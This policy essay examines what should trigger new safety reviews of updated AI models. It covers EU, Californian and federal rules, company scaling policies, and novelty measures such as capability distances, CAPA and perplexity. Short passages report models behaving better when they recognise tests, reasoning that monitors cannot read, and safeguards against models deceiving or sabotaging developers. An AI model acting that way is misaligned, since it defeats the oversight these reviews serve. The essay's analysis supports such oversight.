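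The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. Suppose the reference model scored 40 on a hacking benchmark and 55 on a biology benchmark, and the new model scores 47 and 52. If the tests are relevant and nothing else has changed, the new model could qualify for biological risk but probably not for cyber risk.

Qualifying mainly relieves the company of outside scrutiny. It no longer has to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, or give such evaluators free access to the model after release. It may also be able to skip the six-monthly update and the published summary of its report. It must still explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

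OpenAI's reasoning about the August version of Sol would only partly fit this scheme, because the Code requires benchmarks relevant to the specific risk. A test of general intelligence might be a poor measure of whether a model can speed up AI research.

The Code does not state explicitly whether a similarly safe model can later serve as a reference itself. Apparently it cannot, because a reference must have completed the full assessment and a similarly safe model may have skipped parts of it. If the AI Office took the other view, negligible increases could add up from release to release, as with medical devices. The Code could settle the matter by requiring every reference to have passed all the tests itself.

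The Code is stricter than American device law when a reference model loses its status. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference for any model that relied on it, or to complete everything that model had skipped. Under a similar rule, the makers of hip implants whose only predicate turned out to be defective would have had to find a sounder one or go through full approval.

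## What makes American laws and AI companies review a model again?

The EU's code of practice gives several reasons to update a model's safety report, including new knowledge about an unchanged model. American rules depend mostly on a model's release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced, or "frontier", models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Congress has three proposals before it. AI companies also have their own policies, which carry legal weight in California because the state's law lets the companies define a key term.

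### California's "substantially modified" model

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes that a model is among the most capable. The count includes later training by the same developer, so a company that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in later training has made a frontier model. Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a frontier developer only if their own training uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The organisation in Hacker and Holweg's example, which trains an advanced model on hate speech, would therefore fall outside California's law as well as the EU's one-third rule.

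California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk of a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in one incident. Smaller developers have to publish less, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law does not prescribe particular tests for either group, so when a model counts as new, the immediate effect is that its developer must publish information about it.

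SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining when they consider a model "substantially modified enough to require" a transparency report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Developers therefore write the test they apply to their own models, whereas American reactor owners answer eight questions written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

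Because developers can choose how to define a substantial modification, identical updates could create different duties. Suppose an update raises a model's score on a hacking test from 48 to 55 without changing its overall risk rating. A company that counts a rise of five points or more on any test of dangerous abilities would have to publish a report. Another company might require a change in the risk rating, so it would not have to publish one. A third might count only models from a new initial training run. All three definitions sound reasonable, and a developer can choose among them knowing roughly which planned releases each would cover.

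Smaller frontier developers have to publish a transparency report for a substantially modified model, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Only large developers have to publish a framework, so smaller ones have no duty to define the term themselves.

A self-written definition is still better than none, because once a large developer has published it, the state can hold the company to it and outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Analysts disagree about whether anyone will check systematically. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe the law as trusting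 companies to design their own risk management while giving the government power to verify their claims. But they concede part of the objection when they say that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Correcting a poor definition in SB 53 could be slow because California would generally have to pass another law. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general revise some of the main definitions by regulation, but the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FDA, by contrast, could issue new guidance when it found that its first reading of "new tobacco product" was too broad.

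Some duties under SB 53 recur on a schedule instead. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes that a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" it specifies. This reporting requirement covers unreleased models, for which a trigger based on public release would come too late.

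### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law than it does now. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* covered the bill in June 2025, after the legislature had passed it but before the governor had signed it. That version had a compute threshold and a spending threshold, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

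The New York bill also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, if the computing behind them had cost more than $5 million. A distilled model can retain much of the larger model's ability while using far less compute, so a rule based only on 10²⁶ FLOP can miss it. As in medical device law, ancestry mattered, but here it would have brought a model under the law instead of sparing it full review.

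Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that moved it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue limit. Illinois followed with S.B. 315. Singer and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by SB 53, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. As more states adopt this approach, more will depend on how companies define their own triggers for review.

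### Three proposals in Congress

The three federal proposals would reduce that dependence to different degrees. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what would trigger an evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Obernolte introduced the bill in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. A developer's duties would depend on its size and would include model cards, independent audits and "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer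 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A model card describes a particular model, so a developer required to write one must decide when an update becomes a new model. An auditor reviewing the whole company can avoid that question by looking at everything the company has released since the last visit.

Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. It relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. If it passed, California's wording would still matter.

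Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A licence requirement is a much heavier burden than a transparency report, so the definition of a release would matter more. OpenAI would have needed approval for its August versions of Sol and Luna if the Act covered every updated version, but not if it covered only new model names, because those versions kept their old names.

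The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require review earliest in a model's life. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy describes the aim as making companies show that they have "done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use". Under the discussion draft that followed in December, government evaluators inside the companies would also test models before internal deployment, so a company could not use a powerful model in its own research for months and have it tested only just before release to customers.

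The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing frontier models. Such a limit differs from both a novelty trigger and a capability threshold. Suppose the limit were ten points on a hacking test in any three months. One 12-point update would exceed it, and so would three monthly updates of four points each. A ten-point novelty trigger that compared each model only with the one before would miss the three smaller updates.

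Such a limit allows unlimited progress as long as it is slow enough. A model that gained nine points every quarter would never exceed the limit, but it would go from 20 to 92 in two years. A regulator would still need a capability threshold to decide when a model was too dangerous, and SAFE's safety standards might supply one. Somebody would also have to choose the tests carefully, because a company's models could improve quickly in an ability that nobody was measuring. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but they would share the problems of other compute-based rules.

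The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Until Congress passes a law, the companies use their own policies to decide most of the cases that state law leaves open.

### From multiples to judgement

Those policies originally used numbers to set when a model needed another review. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. All three used "effective compute", which combines the computing power used for a model with gains in how efficiently the developer uses it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts tripling both compute and efficiency as a ninefold increase.

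The companies chose quite different multiples. The last column shows how often each would have required testing if effective compute had grown steadily by a factor of ten a year, which is an invented rate:

| First policy | Increase that called for new tests | Other trigger | Time to reach the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | Three months of fine-tuning | 7.2 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | Major algorithmic breakthrough | 3.6 months |
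| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 9.3 months |

The time limits covered improvements that use little compute, such as fine-tuning or better prompting. At this rate of growth, the three-month rule would have required Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test well before they reached their multiples.

Anthropic planned to run new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should pass its tests by enough that one with six times the effective compute would probably still be below the dangerous level. The company would therefore test again before using up the buffer. This plan depended on predicting how abilities grow with compute. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for the company to be confident about how large the buffer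 should be.

At the same time, the company lengthened the period for fine-tuning from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams focus on running tests often instead of improving them. Regulators rarely consider this drawback of frequent review. But a company that wanted fewer reviews would be expected to give the same reason, so evidence that the tests improved afterwards would make the explanation more persuasive.

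Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. The policy defined that phrase as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anyone with the company's figures could have worked out whether a model met this definition.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and abandoned that definition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the change broke promises many people had relied on. He is discussing the whole policy, but the description fits the review trigger well.

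### Anthropic's calendar and its exception

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, schedules reviews mainly by the calendar. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The policy states explicitly that these reports will not accompany every new model.

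Anthropic makes two exceptions. It will publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so the deadline doesn't prevent delays in assessing the model.

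The policy no longer defines how large a difference is significant. It also allows the baseline to move with each release, because the earlier analysis can be in a system card or a Risk Report. Suppose a Risk Report in January covers a model with a score of 50, and Anthropic then releases models that score 54, 58 and 62, each with a system card that discusses the risks. If ten points counted as significant, none of these releases would require an extra analysis, because each model is only four points above the one before, although the last is 12 points above the model in the report. But the next Risk Report is due within six months and has to cover every model still on public release. No such deadline existed for the pacemaker wires in the earlier example, so they could get worse for decades.

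Comparing a new model with all its predecessors can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose one model is very good at biology but poor at working alone, and another is the reverse. A new model that matches the first at biology and the second at working alone may not be significantly more capable than both in any single respect, yet it might be the first that could carry out a dangerous biological project without help. The DePuy hip similarly combined features from several older hips. A careful reviewer would notice the new combination, and the phrase "significantly more capable" is broad enough to let Anthropic act on it, but it does not require the company to look for such combinations.

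The trigger for public models also mentions only capability. A new model that had the same abilities but was more likely to deceive its users would not set it off, though it might set off the trigger for internal models, which refers to risk. Anthropic plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. The check will not cover substance, so the reviewer could easily confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time but would have less to say about whether Anthropic was right to consider a model unremarkable.

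Anthropic's policy does not determine what the company must do under California law. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents, so a model could count as substantially modified under the law without being significantly more capable under the policy.

### What each rule compares

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also replaced their multiples with descriptions of what needs review. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, if no existing safeguards report covers the risks of that threshold. Its examples include a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promises, as quoted earlier, to reassess later versions that are materially better.

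| Rule | What calls for a new review or report | What the developer compares the model with |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | The existing model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The calendar, or a significantly more capable model | All models it has publicly analysed |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold without suitable safeguards | The risks covered by existing safeguards reports |
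| Google DeepMind, 2025 | New capabilities or a material increase in performance | Earlier versions of the model |

OpenAI's rule is the least like a novelty test and the most closely tied to harm. It would trigger a review of a model that barely improves but crosses a threshold, which the other companies' wording might not. But it depends on OpenAI's forecast of what is plausible, and it gives less reason to re-examine a model whose behaviour has changed in ways the thresholds don't cover.

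### Disputes over missing reports

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. But the model was better at coding than GPT-4o, which it was meant to improve on, and could take in about a million tokens (short pieces of text) at a time.

OpenAI gave a fuller reason in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and was not more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model for which OpenAI had published a card. So critics compared GPT-4.1 with its predecessor, while OpenAI compared it with the most capable model the company had reviewed. Anthropic's current policy would support OpenAI's choice of baseline.

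That choice is defensible for a risk that rises with general ability, such as help with making a weapon, but much less so for behaviour. After the release, the safety researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o when both had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's could not have predicted that. OpenAI had not broken any law by leaving out the card, since SB 53 did not yet exist. Under SB 53, the company would have had to decide whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model before considering the question of modification. That first decision would have depended on training compute, not on whether o3 was smarter.

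Nobody doubted that Gemini 2.5 Pro was new, so Google's delay concerned the other half of the trigger, the release. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. SB 53 would make this defence harder because it treats a model as deployed when third parties can use it. However, it exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company might still describe an early public version as a test. American courts closed a similar gap in patent law when they held that sales count even if they are secret.

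The best-known complaint under SB 53 so far concerns the wording of a company's own framework, which the law makes binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability. It said it was confident it had complied, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

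That dispute was about safeguards, but the term "substantially modified" could easily cause a similar one. A company would write the definition, apply it to its own model, and explain what it had meant after somebody complained, when the model would already be in use.

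## Can the newness of an AI model be measured?

California's law lets developers decide when a model is "substantially modified", and a developer can define the phrase very vaguely. A measurement would leave less room for argument. Pacchiardi and colleagues, in their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to get one. A regulator can test the old and new versions and measure how differently they behave, or it can predict the change in behaviour from a measurement of the modification itself, such as the computing power it took. Testing is more direct, but prediction is usually faster and cheaper.

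The study doesn't say how different a model must be to count as new. It treats the question as having no objective answer and leaves the choice to policymakers. It says an estimate of how many modified models each possible threshold would cover would help, but it didn't have that data.

### Distances between capability profiles

The study favours comparing capability profiles, which list a model's ability scores in several broad domains. Testers grade questions by how much they demand of a model, and the model's score in a domain depends on the hardest questions it can answer reliably. The choice of benchmark affects these scores less than it affects an ordinary percentage score, as long as the grading predicts how difficult questions are for models.

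There are several ways to turn two profiles into a single distance. The sum-of-differences distance, which mathematicians call L1, adds up the changes in all the domains and ignores their direction. The largest-difference distance, or L∞ (L-infinity), is the biggest change in any one domain. If O is the old score in a domain and N the new one:

- L1 = the sum of |N − O| over all domains
- L∞ = the largest value of |N − O| in any domain

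A regulator could score models out of 100 in each of four domains and call a model new if its score differences from an earlier model add up to more than 10. Alternatively, it could call a model new if the largest single difference exceeds 5.

| Change | Sum of differences (limit 10) | Largest difference (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 in all four domains | 12: new | 3: not new |
| +8 in one domain | 8: not new | 8: new |
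| +3 in one domain, compared with the previous version | 3: not new | 3: not new |
| Five such steps, compared with the first version | 15: new | 15: new |

The last two rows describe the same series of updates. If the regulator compares each version only with the one before, no version counts as new under either rule, although the last is 15 points better than the first. If it compares each version with the first instead, the second update counts as new under the largest-difference rule and the fourth under the sum rule.

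Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it accounts for every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. A regulator could therefore keep a running total, but this doesn't help if the total resets to zero after each release, as it does when the baseline moves.

The preference for the sum is questionable for safety purposes. An eight-point gain in one dangerous ability probably matters more than a three-point gain in every domain, and a regulator could apply both limits. The breadth of the domains is a more serious problem because, as the study acknowledges, this kind of profile won't show when a model has improved at only a few specific tasks. Fine-tuning a model on virology, for example, might raise a broad score for scientific knowledge by only one point. A regulator would need to add separate scores for hacking, biology and any other ability it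 worried about.

### Agreement between answers

Two versions of a model can have the same profile and still get different questions wrong. The study's other direct measure compares their answers one by one, using a score called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Testers give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each assigns to each option. The calculation has three steps:

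1. Find the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the two versions' probabilities for each option and add up the results, then average over all the questions. If each version simply picks one option, this is the share of questions on which they pick the same one.
2. Find the chance agreement, which is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. They agree when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.
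3. CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the old and new versions are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, and their observed agreement is 0.90. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and with three wrong options they would pick the same one a third of the time, which adds about 0.013. Chance agreement is about 0.653, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.247 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models.

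Correcting for chance can change the result greatly. If both versions were 95% accurate, their chance agreement would be about 0.903. An observed agreement of 0.90 would then give a score slightly below zero, because the two versions would rarely make the same mistakes.

CAPA can also miss a large jump in ability. On a test of 1,000 questions, 30 of them much harder than the rest, a new version might answer the 970 easier questions exactly as the old one did and solve the 30 hardest for the first time. The two versions would still agree on 97% of the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend profiles for general-purpose models. They consider CAPA useful when a regulator cares about changes in a particular field and can choose the questions to suit.

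The full version of the score gives odd results for models that spread their probability across several options. If a model gives the right option a probability of 80% on every question and divides the rest evenly among the other three, its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.653. This is the same as the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is zero. A regulator would first have to calculate the old model's score against itself, then check how far the new version's score against the old model falls below that.

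Outsiders often can't see a model's probabilities. They can instead treat whichever option it picks as having a probability of 1, which removes the oddity, but Goel and colleagues found that this simpler score was a poorer guide to how models behave in use. Both versions are also designed mainly for multiple-choice questions, whereas an AI agent repairing software does not choose from a list of options.

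### What the comparisons miss

Neither measure captures changes in a model's tendencies, such as becoming more likely to deceive users. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile that would score these tendencies, but leave the details to future work.

Companies have begun to publish scores of this kind. In December 2026 Anthropic released results from automated audits of four Claude models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, part of an apparent improvement may come only from recognising tests more often.

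A model's abilities are hard to measure because testers find only what they manage to draw out. Better prompts, added tools, and choosing the best of many answers can all raise a score without changing the model. If testing methods improve between reviews, an unchanged model will seem to have become more capable. If testers put less effort into the second review, they may miss a real gain.

Anthropic compared its own models with OpenAI's using an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI model as it is available to the public. Some of the three-point gap may come from this difference in setup. When the question is whether a model has changed, testers can largely avoid this problem by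 running the old version again with the new methods, because any ability that both versions then show is not new.

Scores are uncertain even when the methods are identical. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the original index, with an uncertainty range of nearly seven points, from 151.54 to 158.38. On the in-house version, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5. If scores on that version are similarly uncertain, a difference of that size between two models could be partly due to chance.

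Noise affects the two distances differently. The sum ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors in different domains never cancel out. If repeated tests of an unchanged model differ by 1.5 points on average in each of four domains, the sum will average 6, more than half of a limit of 10. The largest difference becomes less reliable as a regulator adds domains. With 20 domains and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Longer tests would reduce both problems but would be more expensive.

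Old tests also stop measuring progress. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Even an enormous improvement over GPT-4.1 could therefore add only about three points, which is below the five-point limit in the example above.

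This is an extreme case of a general problem with adding up score differences. A test can usually show which of two models is better, but a point gained at the top of the scale may represent far more progress than a point gained in the middle, and the sum counts them equally. Grading the questions by difficulty helps, as long as someone keeps writing harder ones.

### Compute and other stand-ins

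Since testing is laborious and imperfect, a regulator might prefer to measure the modification. Pacchiardi and colleagues set out five possible criteria in a table and mark the kinds of change to which each applies. Rearranged, with their three identical columns merged, it looks like this:

| Possible criterion | Fine-tuning, distillation or unlearning | Pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
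| Money spent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute used | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Yes | Depends on the method | No |
| Variety of data | Yes | Depends on the method | No |
| Strength of the change | Yes, such as the number of parameters changed | Yes | Yes |

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, and pruning deletes parts of it to make it smaller. For quantization, the table's only criterion is the strength of the compression. A rule based on compute would treat a heavily compressed model as unchanged, even if the compression had damaged it.

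The study proposes testing whether these criteria work. Researchers would systematically vary one kind of modification, apply it to several models, and measure how much each model's capability profile changes. A regulator could base a limit on a criterion only if that criterion predicted the change well. The suggested experiment would compress models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and test each result. The models it names, such as GPT-2, are small and old, so the same limits might not suit a much larger one.

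The results would also depend on the method and on whether the change adds or removes an ability. Training a small adapter takes less compute than retraining all the weights, so the same amount of compute can produce very different amounts of change. It is also much easier to remove an ability from a model than to add one. An amount of compute too small to teach a model chemistry might be more than enough to stop it from refusing chemistry questions.

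In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that any direct regulation of companies and individuals who modify somebody else's model should ideally reach only those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A modification can do that by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, even if the person making it intends neither. Williams et al. also warn that these developers may know too little about the original model to identify the risks they have created. This would also make it hard for them to measure how far their version is from the original, unless the original's developer published the profile.

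Lawmakers have chosen compute as their proxy, in the EU's one-third rule for modified models and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's law. Compute is easy to measure, but it has become a weaker indicator of capability.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had generally assumed that they took more. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, attributes the disclosure to co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who say that algorithms have improved faster than computing power has grown. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

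Because of the word "most", the statement is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026). The limit may still catch the most powerful models while missing others close behind. Missing those models is a problem for a rule meant to cover the frontier, particularly since McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes training done after the first large run.

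A fixed limit also goes out of date. If developers could get the same ability from a third as much compute each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Epoch AI compares models' scores with the compute used to train them to try to separate this effect from that of larger training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from another Chinese outlet, Anthropic has recommended a lower limit of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June, even though it expects this to cover more of its own models. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

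A lower limit would make the law cover more models, but it would not help much in deciding which updates to review, because once a model exceeds the limit, every later version does too. The one-third rule measures the change itself. But an outsider with better training methods than the original developer can do far more with a third of the compute, so this limit also becomes looser as methods improve.

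### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that companies should track how well their models predict it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower score is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the measure uses the probability of the one that does. Suppose those probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for three tokens in a row. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm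 of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss, which here is about 1.39.

Pachocki published this figure for models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that was kept out of the training data. It took the measurements before the later stage of training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

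Pachocki's main concern is the pace of development. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November is at 0.732.

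Measuring newness by perplexity would avoid several of the problems with ordinary tests. Perplexity is far less prone to saturation, and testers don't have to find clever prompts. A sudden drop could be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure perplexity before they finish the model.

The trouble is how much happens after that point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures and described three drawbacks. The first is that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's figures, set beside Anthropic's capability scores, show how much this can matter:

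| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 and GPT-4o have nearly the same perplexity, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

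This is a worse defect in a novelty trigger than in a limit on the pace of development. If a company builds several releases on one pretrained model, they all have the same perplexity by definition, however much the later training changes them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models were released almost three years apart. A trigger based on perplexity could therefore let a safety review of GPT-4 cover GPT-5.2, which hardly anyone would want.

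The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a company could make its perplexity look worse at almost no cost. For example, it could adjust the last part of pretraining without weakening the finished product, and customers would never notice. Lowering a broad capability score is more expensive, because the company has to sell a worse model or lie about it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that someone could quite easily sabotage the result on a known dataset.

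The third drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining would probably rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan cites the audit scores above, in which the models with stronger pretraining behaved better, but they cover only four models and he acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary. OpenAI worries instead that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks monitoring models will improve as well.

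Comparing companies raises another problem, because perplexity is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, giving a loss of 0.92 per token, and the other into 1,800, giving 0.67. Only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would be one way. A rule that compared a company's models only with each other would need the adjustment whenever the company changed how it divides text, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

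Lower perplexity does not always mean more correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine of ten yes-or-no questions and 1% on the tenth. Another gives it 70% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. The first model gets nine right and the second gets eight, but the second has the lower perplexity, about 1.6 against 1.7, because a single confident mistake greatly raises the first model's perplexity.

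Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures for unreleased models. Perplexity could also serve as an early warning that a model needs a fresh safety review. A reviewer who saw a clear drop would know, before the model was finished, that the developer had a new base model and that the old safety findings probably would not carry over. An unchanged figure would not justify skipping the tests.

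## Should newness trigger review, or something else?

Because newness is hard to measure, a regulator might prefer a trigger that does not depend on it. The trigger could be a dangerous level of ability, a set date, any release, the size of the company, a risky use or an accident.

The main argument for a novelty trigger is that reviewers are scarce. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the safety part of the EU's code of practice, gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for preparing, running and analysing the tests of most risks. OpenAI left about that long between its July and August versions of Sol, so fully testing every update would mean testing continuously. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a new American regulator would also have many duties, including licensing outside evaluators, handling confidential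 incident reports, revising the Act's coverage thresholds and defining "substantial modification". A novelty trigger would let its staff leave routine updates alone and concentrate on what nobody has examined.

Regulators could once guess more easily which models those would be. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they could track a company's computing power and energy and roughly predict how large an advance its next model would be. Those predictions work less well now that so much improvement comes from later training.

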